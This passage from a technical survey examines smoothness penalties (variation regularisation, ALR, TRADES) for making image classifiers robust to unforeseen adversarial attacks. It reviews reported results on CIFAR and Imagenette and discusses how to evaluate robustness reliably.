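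average over (x, y) of [ φ(y × f(x)) + max over x′ in S(x) of φ(f(x) × f(x′)/c) ].

Here φ is a decreasing function such as log₂(1 + e^(−a)), and a larger constant c makes the penalty weaker. The product f(x) × f(x′) is negative when the perturbation changes the answer. With c = 1 and a clean score of 2, a perturbed score of 1 gives a penalty of 0.18, while a perturbed score of −1 gives 3.07. The penalty doesn't use the label, so it favours stable answers even when they are wrong.

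With more than two classes, TRADES compares the softmax probabilities p for the clean image with the probabilities q for the perturbed one. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over classes of p × ln(p/q), which is zero when p and q are equal for every class.

Adversarial logit pairing first finds the perturbed image x′ with the highest loss, which requires the label. It then adds λ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ to the objective. Adversarial ℓ2 regularisation (ALR), which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the same form but searches for the x′ whose logits are furthest from the clean ones:

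λ × max over x′ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖.

To see how the penalties differ, suppose the source set contains only three versions of a cat picture. The clean version has logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for ship. Version A swaps the cat and dog logits, and version B raises the cat logit to 6.

| Penalty | Outputs compared | Value, before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | Clean and B (largest KL divergence) | 0.84 |
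| Adversarial logit pairing | Clean and A (highest loss) | 1.41 |
| ALR | Clean and B (furthest logits from clean) | 4.00 |
| Variation | A and B (furthest pair) | 5.10 |

Version B makes the network more confident in the correct answer, so logit pairing doesn't penalise it, but ALR and the variation penalty do so heavily. There is some reason to penalise it. In a linear network, if one perturbation raises the cat logit by 4, the opposite one lowers it by 4, and an attacker with a different perturbation set may be able to use that opposite perturbation. In a real network, the opposite perturbation may have no such effect, in which case the penalty discourages harmless changes in confidence.

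TRADES is less sensitive to changes in the logits once the network is confident. If a perturbation raises the cat logit from 10 to 15 while the other two stay at 0, the KL divergence is below 0.001, but the distance between the original and perturbed logits is 5.

### Variation is at most twice the ALR distance

Let A be the largest distance from the clean logits h(x) to any perturbed logits, and let V be the largest distance between any two sets of perturbed logits. V is at least A, because the clean image belongs to the source set and can serve as one of the pair. The triangle inequality gives the upper limit:

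‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x)‖ + ‖h(x) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ 2A.

So A ≤ V ≤ 2A for every image, and the same holds for the averages. V can reach both limits. A linear network on an ℓ2 ball has V = 2A, because the two inputs whose outputs differ most lie at opposite ends of the ball. For the network |x| at x = 0, every perturbed output lies on the same side of the clean one, so V = A. In the cat example, V is 1.27 times A.

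Penalising either quantity therefore also limits the other, and ALR needs less computation because its search perturbs one image instead of two. The same λ can penalise variation up to twice as heavily, so values of λ for the two penalties are not directly comparable.

### Results for AT-VR

In their main 2022 tests, Dai and colleagues trained each network for 200 epochs and combined every new attack with the source attack. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

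| Source set | λ | Clean | Source attack | ℓ∞, 12/255 | ℓ2, radius 1 | StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 0 | 88.49% | 66.65% | 6.44% | 34.72% | 0.76% | 0.33% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 1 | 85.21% | 67.38% | 13.43% | 40.74% | 34.40% | 11.77% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0 | 82.83% | 47.47% | 28.09% | 24.94% | 4.38% | 2.48% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.5 | 72.91% | 48.84% | 33.69% | 24.38% | 18.62% | 12.59% |

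The penalty preserved robustness to the source attack in both cases. The largest gains were against StAdv, which is surprising for a penalty measured over an ℓp ball. With an ℓ2 source, union accuracy rose by 3.5 points for each point of clean accuracy lost, but with an ℓ∞ source it rose by only about one point. The penalty also did not improve the ℓ∞-trained network's robustness to ℓ2 perturbations of radius 1.

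These differences are larger than the variation between runs. Over three runs, the penalty lowered mean clean accuracy from 88.29% to 84.71% with the ℓ2 source and from 83.01% to 74.24% with the ℓ∞ source. It raised mean union accuracy from 0.52% to 11.58% with the ℓ2 source and from 2.16% to 13.35% with the ℓ∞ source. StAdv accuracy varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points for the ℓ2-trained networks with the penalty. For each network, the paper reports results from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on the test set, which probably makes all the source figures slightly optimistic.

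The ReColor results from 2022 are harder to trust. For the ℓ2-trained network with the penalty, one table reports 67.30% accuracy when an image must be classified correctly under both ReColor and the source attack, but another reports 60.07% under ReColor alone. Adding an attack should not raise accuracy, so the ReColor attack was probably weaker in the first evaluation. This hardly affects union accuracy, which is 11.77% and 11.27% in the two tables, because the ℓ∞ attack limits it.

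Results on other networks and datasets varied:

| Dataset and network | Source, λ | Clean, without → with penalty | Union, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | ℓ∞, 0.7 | 85.93% → 72.73% | 1.10% → 14.72% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 79.67% → 77.80% | 4.35% → 6.83% |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | ℓ2, 1 | 88.94% → 85.22% | 0.00% → 6.80% |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 80.56% → 78.01% | 25.68% → 31.82% |
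| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ℓ2, 0.75 | 60.92% → 51.53% | 0.40% → 3.11% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ℓ∞, 0.2 | 54.94% → 48.97% | 2.42% → 3.48% |

WRN-28-10 is a wide residual network, and VGG-16 is an older design without residual connections. The results are weakest on CIFAR-100, where union accuracy rises by 1 to 3 points but clean accuracy falls by 6 to 9.

Dai and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 directly on all the attacks in the CIFAR-10 test, using the most damaging one for each image. This network had 77.81% clean accuracy and 27.23% union accuracy. AT-VR with an ℓ2 source had 7.4 points more clean accuracy but less than half the union accuracy, so knowing the attacks in advance still improves robustness to them substantially.

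### Adding the variation penalty to TRADES

TRADES already penalises changes in output by comparing the probabilities for a perturbed image with those for the clean one. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES without a variation penalty, using an ℓ2 source and a weight of 6 on the KL term, did about as well as AT-VR against larger ℓp perturbations. Its accuracy was 13.13% at ℓ∞ radius 12/255 and 43.58% at ℓ2 radius 1. But the KL term did little against the warping in StAdv, where accuracy was only 1.89%, and union accuracy was 1.00%.

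Dai and colleagues added a variation penalty with λ = 2 and measured 42.05% accuracy under StAdv and 14.67% union accuracy. Clean accuracy fell from 86.79% to 79.81%, and this time source accuracy also fell, from 68.99% to 64.84%.

The combination worked better with an ℓ∞ source. At λ = 0.5 it raised union accuracy from 3.64% to 11.78%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.67% to 79.11% and source accuracy barely changed. AT-VR without TRADES had almost the same clean accuracy, 79.36%, at λ = 0.3, but its union accuracy was only 8.28%. The advantage did not extend to CIFAR-100, where adding the variation penalty to TRADES with an ℓ∞ source lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points and raised union accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

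### ALR in the 2025 experiments

The 2025 study by Dai and colleagues used WRN-28-10 for CIFAR-10 and started from the ℓ2-trained baseline described earlier. Adding ALR with λ = 1 lowered clean accuracy by only 1.7 points.

| Test | Without penalty | ALR, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.17% | 89.43% |
| ℓ2, radius 0.5 (source) | 69.70% | 69.84% |
| ℓ∞, radius 8/255 | 28.41% | 34.00% |
| ReColor | 44.94% | 65.46% |
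| StAdv | 2.08% | 48.23% |
| Union of the four attacks | 1.24% | 31.27% |

This result can't be compared directly with the much worse 2022 result, because the 2022 union included ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 12/255 and ℓ2 perturbations of radius 1, which are harder to resist. With either method, the ℓ2-trained network with the penalty was least robust to the ℓ∞ attack, so a larger ℓ∞ radius would lower the 31.27% considerably.

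The extra training time for ALR is uncertain. Dai and colleagues report 17.2 hours with the penalty and 8.7 without it in one table, but 11.2 and 8.4 in another. They count hours only up to the epoch they selected, so the figures depend partly on when the best epoch occurred. A one-step ALR search should add only about three passes to the usual 11, which fits the 11.2-hour figure better.

Penalising the logits worked better than penalising the features that enter the last layer. With ALR on those features and λ = 5, clean accuracy was 83.70% and union accuracy was 20.16%, both well below the logit results. In 2022, AT-VR on features came closer to the logit results, with 84.75% clean accuracy and 10.83% union accuracy for an ℓ2-trained ResNet-18. Part of the difference may come from the choice of λ, since distances between features and between logits have different scales.

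ALR also helped on Imagenette, where it raised the union accuracy of an ℓ2-trained ResNet-18 from 3.16% to 18.01% and lowered clean accuracy by half a percentage point. Like AT-VR, it helped little on CIFAR-100. With an ℓ2 source, union accuracy rose from 2.34% to 4.37%, while clean accuracy fell from 67.75% to 63.53%.

### Twelve attacks and four penalties

Dai and colleagues also compared ALR and the variation penalty with two penalties that need no search and take less compute. These add uniform or Gaussian noise to an image and penalise the distance between its noisy and clean logits. The researchers added each of the four penalties to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, then tested the networks against ℓ2, ℓ∞, StAdv, ReColor and the eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA.

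| Source and penalty | Clean | Source attack | StAdv | ReColor | Glitch | Mean of 12 | Union of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, none | 91.08% | 70.02% | 0.79% | 33.69% | 80.30% | 44.25% | 0.10% |
| ℓ2, variation (λ = 0.2) | 89.99% | 70.38% | 13.41% | 48.99% | 80.07% | 48.94% | 5.40% |
| ℓ2, ALR (λ = 0.5) | 89.57% | 70.29% | 17.44% | 51.04% | 79.66% | 48.92% | 5.94% |
| ℓ2, uniform noise (λ = 5) | 88.34% | 66.66% | 26.22% | 60.22% | 77.60% | 49.16% | 6.23% |
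| ℓ2, Gaussian noise (λ = 0.5) | 86.89% | 68.19% | 16.54% | 58.32% | 76.99% | 49.33% | 4.18% |
| ℓ∞, none | 85.53% | 50.98% | 6.34% | 56.27% | 75.94% | 48.66% | 1.31% |
| ℓ∞, variation (λ = 0.2) | 82.58% | 51.53% | 18.98% | 62.12% | 71.72% | 50.50% | 5.08% |
| ℓ∞, ALR (λ = 0.5) | 83.18% | 51.47% | 19.50% | 61.02% | 73.57% | 50.02% | 5.52% |
| ℓ∞, uniform noise (λ = 5) | 78.04% | 40.59% | 42.25% | 70.00% | 67.08% | 51.63% | 8.36% |
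| ℓ∞, Gaussian noise (λ = 0.5) | 80.65% | 46.12% | 34.57% | 70.49% | 70.73% | 52.06% | 6.28% |

ALR and the variation penalty performed almost equally well, as the inequality between them suggests. ALR had the heavier weight here, because its term was 0.5 × A, while the variation term, 0.2 × V, was at most 0.4 × A.

With an ℓ2 source, ALR raised mean accuracy over the twelve attacks by 4.7 points, but StAdv and ReColor accounted for three-fifths of that gain. The mean gain for the other ten attacks was 2.2 points, including 7.5 for Pixel and 4.1 for Snow. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points under both Gabor, which overlays striped noise, and Kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured polygons.

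Accuracy under the colour-shifting Glitch attack fell with every penalty, mostly because clean accuracy fell. In all ten networks, accuracy under Glitch was between 86% and 89% of clean accuracy, so the attack succeeded about as often as it did without a penalty on images that the network classified correctly when clean. The attack is so weak that the few images a penalty protects cannot make up for the extra mistakes on clean ones.

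The noise penalties did surprisingly well on attacks not used in training. With ℓ∞ as the source attack, uniform noise gave the highest union accuracy in the table, 8.36%. But it lowered accuracy under the source attack by 10 points and clean accuracy by 7.5 points, whereas ALR and the variation penalty maintained accuracy under the source attack.

One possible reason is that the noise goes far beyond the source set. The Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, so if colour values run from 0 to 1, a typical draw moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 11 in ℓ2 distance, compared with a source radius of 0.5. A penalty at that distance limits output changes that ALR does not measure, but does less to limit changes in the worst directions close to the image.

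StAdv accuracy in the 2025 study also depends heavily on the evaluation. For ALR with an ℓ∞ source and λ = 0.5, another table gives the same clean accuracy, 83.18%, which suggests that it is the same network, but gives a StAdv accuracy of 34.78% rather than 19.50%. It is safer to rely on the stronger evaluation, and the 48.23% for the ℓ2-trained network with λ = 1 may also be too high. The direction of the effect is clear, since ALR and the variation penalty raised StAdv accuracy by at least 12 points in both halves of the table.

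### Fine-tuning on newly found attacks

The 2025 study mainly aimed to adapt a network already in use. Dai and colleagues consider a defender who deploys a robust network, learns of new attacks one at a time, and has limited time to restore robustness to every known attack. Training from scratch after each discovery takes too long, so the defender fine-tunes the existing network for ten epochs. A smoothness penalty might give the network some robustness before the update and preserve its robustness to older attacks afterwards.

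Without a penalty, fine-tuning on a new attack can undo some of the robustness gained in earlier training. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned the ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 network on StAdv alone, its accuracy under the ℓ2 attack fell from 69.70% to 45.45%. When they used ALR in both the initial training and the fine-tuning, that accuracy fell from 69.84% to 62.22%.

They compared three ways of choosing the training attack. One uses only the newest attack. Another runs every known attack on each image and trains on the worst result. The third, adapted from a method by Croce and Hein, samples one known attack per batch, with probability proportional to the network's recent average loss under it. If that loss is 0.6 for StAdv and 0.3 for ℓ2, two batches in three use StAdv. ALR uses the same attack as the batch, but has it maximise the distance between logits instead of the classification loss.

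New attacks arrived in the order StAdv, ℓ∞, ReColor. The table gives union accuracy over all the attacks known at each point. The ALR columns give results for the network trained with ALR at λ = 1 and then fine-tuned with λ = 0.5.

| Newest attack | Worst known attack | Newest only | Newest only, ALR | Sampled | Sampled, ALR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StAdv | 51.32% | 41.05% | 55.04% | 48.13% | 55.83% |
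| ℓ∞ | 35.18% | 7.95% | 36.66% | 28.96% | 35.68% |
| ReColor | 36.02% | 2.49% | 19.20% | 29.44% | 34.92% |
| Total hours of fine-tuning | 18.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 7.0 | 9.7 |

With sampled attacks, ALR raised the final union accuracy by 5.5 points and clean accuracy from 86.64% to 87.62%. The result came within about a point of training on the worst known attack and took roughly half the time. But ALR does not replace training on older attacks. When training used only the newest attack, union accuracy still fell to 19.20% after the ReColor update.

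Before any fine-tuning, the initial network with ALR already had 31.27% union accuracy over the same four attacks, so three rounds of updates with sampled attacks added only 3.7 points. Partway through, after the StAdv update, accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations, which the defender did not yet know about, fell from 34.00% to 15.36%, and union accuracy over all four attacks fell to 15.29%. Adapting to a known attack can therefore reduce protection against an unforeseen one, even with the penalty.

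The whole sequence, including the initial training, took 26.9 hours. Training from scratch on the worst of all four attacks took 61.1 hours and reached 37.44% union accuracy, 2.5 points more. Training from scratch on a randomly chosen attack per batch took 13.2 hours and reached 30.76%.

### Which stage benefits from the penalty

The comparison above changes both the initial training and the fine-tuning. To separate their effects, Dai and colleagues tested all 144 pairings of twelve initial attacks with twelve new attacks on Imagenette. In one set of tests, they trained the initial network without a penalty and added one only during fine-tuning with sampled attacks.

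ALR raised union accuracy over the two attacks for most pairs. The gain was 8.66 points when StAdv was the initial attack and Kaleidoscope the new one, and 7.85 points when ℓ2 was the initial attack and Snow the new one. Clean accuracy usually fell, and when the new attack was ℓ∞, accuracy under the initial attack generally fell too. The variation penalty produced similar gains for some pairs but was less consistent.

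During fine-tuning, noise penalties lowered union accuracy for many pairs, and generally lowered accuracy under both the old attack and the new one. This fits the results from initial training, where they reduced accuracy under the source attack. In the twelve-attack test, improvements on the other eleven attacks could make up for that loss. The score after fine-tuning covers only attacks that the network trained on, and noise penalties lower accuracy on those.

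When only the initial training used a penalty, all four kinds usually improved the network's union accuracy after it had adapted to the new attack. ALR and the variation penalty did so more reliably than noise. For several initial attacks, including StAdv and ReColor, uniform noise had the advantage of giving higher clean accuracy after fine-tuning than using no penalty.

Whether using ALR in both stages helps depends on the dataset. With sampled attacks and the same order of discovery, it raised final union accuracy on Imagenette from 36.31% to 42.62%, though training from scratch on the worst attack reached 55.31%. On CIFAR-100, it lowered final union accuracy from 10.57% to 8.11%, while training from scratch reached 18.74%. Dai and colleagues suggest that resisting several attacks at once is very hard on CIFAR-100, where even clean accuracy is only 60% to 70%.

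The order of the attacks also matters. When Dai and colleagues started with ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 and added StAdv, ReColor and ℓ2 in turn, sampled fine-tuning without a penalty reached 37.23% union accuracy. ALR raised this by only one point. Starting from ℓ2 with ALR had given 34.92%, so here a better first attack helped more than adding ALR.

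## Checking that the robustness is real and broad

Two evaluations of what appears to be the same ALR network gave StAdv accuracies 15 points apart, a difference as large as many of the gains from a smoothness penalty. Anyone judging a penalised network should therefore run four tests, in this order:

1. Check that accuracy holds up under stronger attacks. Some networks look robust only because the attack failed to find their mistakes.
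2. Check that accuracy under attack has improved, and not only the loss. A penalty can flatten the loss just by shrinking the logits.
3. Test many kinds of attack. A large gain against one of them can hide a weakness to another.
4. Check that nobody used the test attacks or test images to tune the network. If someone did, the attacks were not really unforeseen.

### Stronger attacks

For ℓp balls, the usual test is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, built from four attacks:

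1. APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It searches for the highest cross-entropy loss.
2. APGD-DLR runs the same search on the "difference of logits ratio". This is the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits.
3. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help.

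Each attack runs only on the images that survived the ones before it, so the final figure is a union accuracy. The attack settings are the same for every network, so an evaluator can't choose weak settings. Croce and Hein combine different attacks because some networks resist one attack almost completely but not the others, and because two attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images.

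The second attack guards against the gradient vanishing when the logits are large. In the earlier three-class example, the logits were 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for ship. If we multiply them by 1,000, the probability of dog falls to about e^−1000, which a computer stores as zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. The difference of logits ratio stays at 1/3, so PGD can still follow its gradient.

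This is a case of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients don't help an attacker find the perturbations that still fool it. Rounding every colour value to one of a few levels has the same effect, because the output then changes only in jumps and the gradient between them is zero. A gradient penalty might cause a milder form by flattening the loss very close to each image but leaving it steep further out.

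One sign of gradient masking is that an attack without gradients succeeds where attacks that use them fail. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a published defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, accounted for more than 10 points of the drop. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced accuracy to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

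Dai and colleagues published this breakdown for two of their 2022 networks trained with AT-VR. They used versions of the second and third attacks that aim at particular wrong classes. Each column gives the accuracy left after that attack and all earlier ones.

| Source set, λ | Test | APGD-CE | APGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 1 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 68.00% | 67.39% | 67.38% | 67.38% |
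| ℓ2, 1 | ℓ2, 1 | 44.16% | 41.67% | 40.74% | 40.74% |
| ℓ2, 1 | ℓ∞, 12/255 | 18.23% | 14.73% | 13.43% | 13.43% |
| ℓ∞, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 51.56% | 48.84% | 48.84% | 48.84% |
| ℓ∞, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 12/255 | 37.84% | 33.72% | 33.69% | 33.69% |
| ℓ∞, 0.5 | ℓ2, 1 | 30.56% | 24.93% | 24.38% | 24.38% |

Square Attack found no further mistakes in any of the six tests, which is good evidence that these two networks do not mask their gradients. But using APGD-CE alone would have overestimated robust accuracy by up to 6 points. At ℓ∞ radius 12/255, it would have overestimated the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy by 4 points, and the penalty's gain at that radius was less than 6 points.

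AutoAttack does not cover warping or recolouring, so the evaluator has to choose the number of steps for those attacks. Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 10-step ReColor attacks without a penalty. Its accuracy was 86.62% against the 10-step attack but 39.11% against a 100-step version, so it had learned to resist the search procedure more than the recolouring. A network trained with the penalty at λ = 1 kept 72.92% against 100 steps, and its clean accuracy was less than a point lower. Testing with only 10 steps would have made the unpenalised network look very robust and might have hidden most of the penalty's benefit.

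It is sensible to add attack steps and random starts until accuracy stops falling. Another check uses a perturbation so large that every defence must fail. At ℓ∞ radius 0.5, with colour values between 0 and 1, an attacker can turn every CIFAR-10 picture into the same plain grey. A classifier must then give every picture the same label, so its accuracy is 10%. If measured accuracy at that radius is higher, the attack is not working properly.

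### Smaller logits and flatter losses

Dai and colleagues also plotted the gap between source and target loss as the attack grew. Increasing λ shrank the gap for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. Their theory predicts this, but the gap can also shrink without the network becoming more robust. For example, multiplying all the logits by a constant between 0 and 1 shrinks the variation and can flatten the loss curve without changing any predicted class.

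Suppose a network has two classes and its logits for a cat picture are 2 and −2. The worst source perturbation changes them to 1 and −1, and the worst target perturbation changes them to −0.5 and 0.5, so the network misclassifies the picture. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. The table shows the effect of multiplying every logit by 0.1.

| Picture | Margin | Loss | Margin × 0.1 | New loss |
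|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| Worst source perturbation | 2 | 0.13 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Worst target perturbation | −1 | 1.31 | −0.1 | 0.74 |

The gap between source and target loss falls from 1.19 to 0.15. Even the target loss falls by almost half, because the network is now less confident in its wrong answer. The network still classifies the first two pictures correctly and the third incorrectly.

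This change can lower AT-VR's training objective. If the clean picture and the worst source perturbation have the most distant logits in the source set, the variation is 1.41 before scaling and 0.14 after. With λ = 0.5, the objective for this picture falls from 0.83 to 0.67, although the source loss rises. The scaled network has the lower objective here for any λ above about 0.37.

So a smaller loss gap is weak evidence unless accuracy under attack also improves. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty raised the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18's accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 12/255 by almost 6 points, which rescaling cannot do. But for ℓ2 attacks, the penalty flattened the loss curve without improving accuracy at radius 1.

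Dividing the variation by the average clean margin gives a measure of smoothness that does not depend on scale. In the example, this ratio is 0.35 before and after scaling. Croce and colleagues used a different correction to compare published robust networks, dividing each output vector by its length before measuring how quickly it changed. Two of the most robust networks were among the least smooth in their middle layers without this correction, but with it, the smoothness of all the robust networks was within the same order of magnitude at every layer.

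### Nine kinds of attack at twenty strengths

The union scores for AT-VR and ALR cover between four and twelve attacks, mostly at one strength each. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in total. The nine are ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞, StAdv, ReColor, an elastic warp, two attacks on the JPEG-compressed image, and a combination of the perceptual attacks PPGD and LPA. The ℓ∞ radius goes up to about 25/255, three times the usual training radius, and the ℓ2 radius goes up to 2.5, five times the usual one.

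Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the benchmark scores each result against a specialist, a ResNet-18 trained on that attack. The competitiveness ratio is 100 times the network's accuracy divided by the specialist's. A network with 20% accuracy under an attack where the specialist has 50% gets a ratio of 40. The average score is the mean ratio over the 180 attacks and the clean images, and the worst-case score is the lowest of those ratios.

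The 16 networks include three trained with variation regularisation, one with Jin and Rinard's manifold regularisation and one with perceptual training. The others use ordinary adversarial training, TRADES, extra synthetic images or several ℓp attacks at once. These three had the highest worst-case scores:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual training with variation regularisation | 72.47% | 3.30 |
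| Perceptual training | 71.58% | 3.04 |
| Manifold regularisation | 72.14% | 2.47 |

The score of 3.30 is a percentage of the specialist's accuracy, so the network's own accuracy under that attack was lower than 3.3%. If the specialist's accuracy was 50%, for example, the network's was 1.65%. The score is easy to mistake for an accuracy, and Dai and colleagues themselves describe it as 3.3% robustness in their 2024 position paper.

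All three leading networks use a smoothness penalty or perceptual training, but their scores are weak evidence for the variation penalty itself. If both perceptual networks did worst on the same attack, and the specialist had 50% accuracy against it, the difference between 3.30 and 3.04 would be 13 images out of 10,000. Most of the score came from training on perceptual perturbations. The penalty's clearest effect on these two networks was in the 2022 tests, where it raised accuracy under LPA from 9.8% to 30.8%. Union accuracy over ℓ∞, ℓ2, StAdv and ReColor rose only from 27.8% to 28.8%. A network can therefore classify more than a quarter of the images correctly under all four of these attacks and still fail almost completely against one of the 180.

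Average scores were much higher. The best was 67.76, for a network trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks with extra data. The three networks in the table came fourth to sixth. Warps were the hardest attacks to resist, and no network averaged more than 38.48 against the elastic attack or 50.35 against StAdv. When Dai and colleagues added a million synthetic images to perceptual training, the average score rose to 69.14, but the worst-case score hardly changed.

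A worst-case score also needs to be read together with clean accuracy. A network that always answers "cat" is right 10% of the time under every attack. If no specialist exceeds 95% accuracy, this network's worst-case score is at least 10.5, three times the best score on the leaderboard. Similarly, in the benchmark's own ℓ∞ and ℓ2 training runs, the worst-case score was highest at the start, when the network was guessing, and dropped quickly during the first 50 passes through the data.

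The benchmark also measures how sharply accuracy changes between a training attack and another attack of similar difficulty, and lower values are better. Adding variation regularisation lowered the value for all three source sets, from 2,310 to 1,801 for ℓ∞ training, from 1,110 to 905 for ℓ2 training, and from 5,823 to 4,947 for perceptual training. This supports the idea that the penalty makes robustness decline more gradually. But a network that always gives the same answer would score zero, so the measure has the same weakness as the loss gap.

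Some of the scores are probably too high. To save time, the benchmark runs only the second and third parts of AutoAttack and leaves out Square Attack, so it would miss some gradient masking. It also uses only 20 steps for StAdv and ReColor, and the ReColor-trained network above shows how much a longer search can lower a score.

In 2022, Dai and colleagues had already tested their ResNet-18 networks on several of these less common attacks, each combined with the source attack. The penalty raised accuracy in all 14 comparisons, which covered Wasserstein, JPEG, elastic and perceptual attacks, so the benefit is fairly broad. With an ℓ2 source, accuracy rose from 13.49% to 25.67% under the elastic attack and from 3.65% to 24.21% under PPGD. Under LPA, the strongest of these attacks, it rose only from 0.49% to 4.12%, so the network still fails on nearly every image.

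Changing the source set doesn't remove the problem. When Dai and colleagues trained on ReColor with λ = 1, the penalty raised accuracy against a stronger ReColor attack from 21.75% to 66.02%. Accuracy under StAdv, which warps images rather than recolouring them, rose only from zero to 0.20%.

### Training on the test attacks

Another way to judge a penalty is to compare a network trained with it to one trained on all the test attacks. This shows roughly how much robustness is achievable when the attacks are known in advance. Dai and colleagues made this comparison for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, as described earlier, and for four other combinations of dataset and network. The table gives each network's clean accuracy followed by its union accuracy.

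| Dataset and network | All test attacks | AT-VR, ℓ2 source | AT-VR, ℓ∞ source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 77.81%, 27.23% | 85.21%, 11.27% | 72.91%, 10.58% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 67.26%, 26.12% | not tested | 77.80%, 5.38% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 80.98%, 4.98% | not tested | 72.73%, 13.26% |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | 69.32%, 37.25% | 85.22%, 5.83% | 78.01%, 31.03% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 52.06%, 5.04% | 51.53%, 2.26% | 48.97%, 2.59% |

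On a ResNet-18 with an ℓ∞ source, the penalised network is worse on both measures for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. AT-VR comes closest on Imagenette with an ℓ∞ source, where its union accuracy is 6 points lower and its clean accuracy almost 9 points higher. Much of that robustness comes from ℓ∞ training itself, which reached about 26% union accuracy without the penalty.

AT-VR has higher union accuracy than the competing model only on the wide residual network, probably because the competing model was poorly trained there. That model had only 9.83% accuracy under StAdv, an attack used in its training. Dai and colleagues suggest that 100 passes through the data may have been too few.

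The comparison also slightly favours AT-VR. Dai and colleagues trained its networks for 200 epochs and used the test set to select the best epoch, but they used the last epoch for the networks trained on all the attacks.

### When test attacks influence the choice of network

An attack can influence a network without appearing in its training. Suppose a researcher trains five networks with different values of λ, tests them all against StAdv and publishes the best one. None of the five trained on StAdv, but the choice of which to publish depended on it, so StAdv was a foreseen attack, at least in the loose sense. The same is true if the researcher uses StAdv accuracy to decide when to stop training.

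The test images can leak in the same way, as they did when Dai and colleagues used them to pick each network's epoch in 2022. With 10,000 test images and a true accuracy of 50%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.5 points. Picking the best of 20 epochs would add about 0.9 points on average if their sampling errors were independent. Epochs of the same run make many of the same mistakes, so the real bias is probably smaller. The bias also affects networks both with and without the penalty, so it cannot explain an 11-point gain in union accuracy. It could matter on CIFAR-100, where some gains were about 1 point.

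The choice of λ matters more. The 2022 paper reports results for several values of λ in each of eight combinations of dataset, network and source set. In six of them, the λ in the main table has the highest union accuracy on the test attacks. The researchers may not have chosen λ for that reason, since union accuracy usually rises with λ and they published the other values too. But someone who can't see the future attacks could not have known which λ would do best, so the main table probably shows higher union accuracy than they should expect.

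Selecting the best run can introduce a larger error than selecting the best epoch, so a fair comparison uses the mean across runs. For the ℓ2-trained networks with λ = 1, StAdv accuracy varied so much between runs that reporting the best of three would add about 4.5 points on average.

To avoid these problems, a researcher can set aside some of the training images, use them to choose λ and the epoch, and run the test images once at the end. If the researcher tunes λ on one group of attacks, the attacks in the final test should change images in different ways. The elastic attack is based on StAdv, so a network tuned on StAdv has in effect already been tuned on a similar attack.

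### Evidence beyond small image classifiers

The tests of AT-VR and ALR use networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette. Practitioners now often start from a network pretrained on a large dataset. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers this case with 40 pretrained networks of about 5 to 90 million parameters, including convolutional networks, attention-based networks and hybrids. The study fine-tuned each network on six small datasets, including aircraft, flowers and satellite images, and compared ordinary adversarial training with TRADES.

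All training used ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 4/255. The tests used clean images, AutoAttack in ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls, and common corruptions such as blur and snow. TRADES did better overall, and its advantage grew with network size. TRADES helped convolutional and hybrid networks most and made little difference to attention-based ones. The best combination was a large convolutional network with TRADES, which averaged 66% accuracy across all datasets and tests.

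This is encouraging for penalties on output changes, since TRADES contains one. But the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty, because TRADES also computes its classification loss on clean images, while adversarial training uses perturbed ones. The study did not test variation, Lipschitz or activation-pattern penalties. Its corruptions are also random, so no attacker searches for the worst warp or recolouring. TRADES alone did little against StAdv on CIFAR-10, and a good average in the 2025 study may hide the same weakness.

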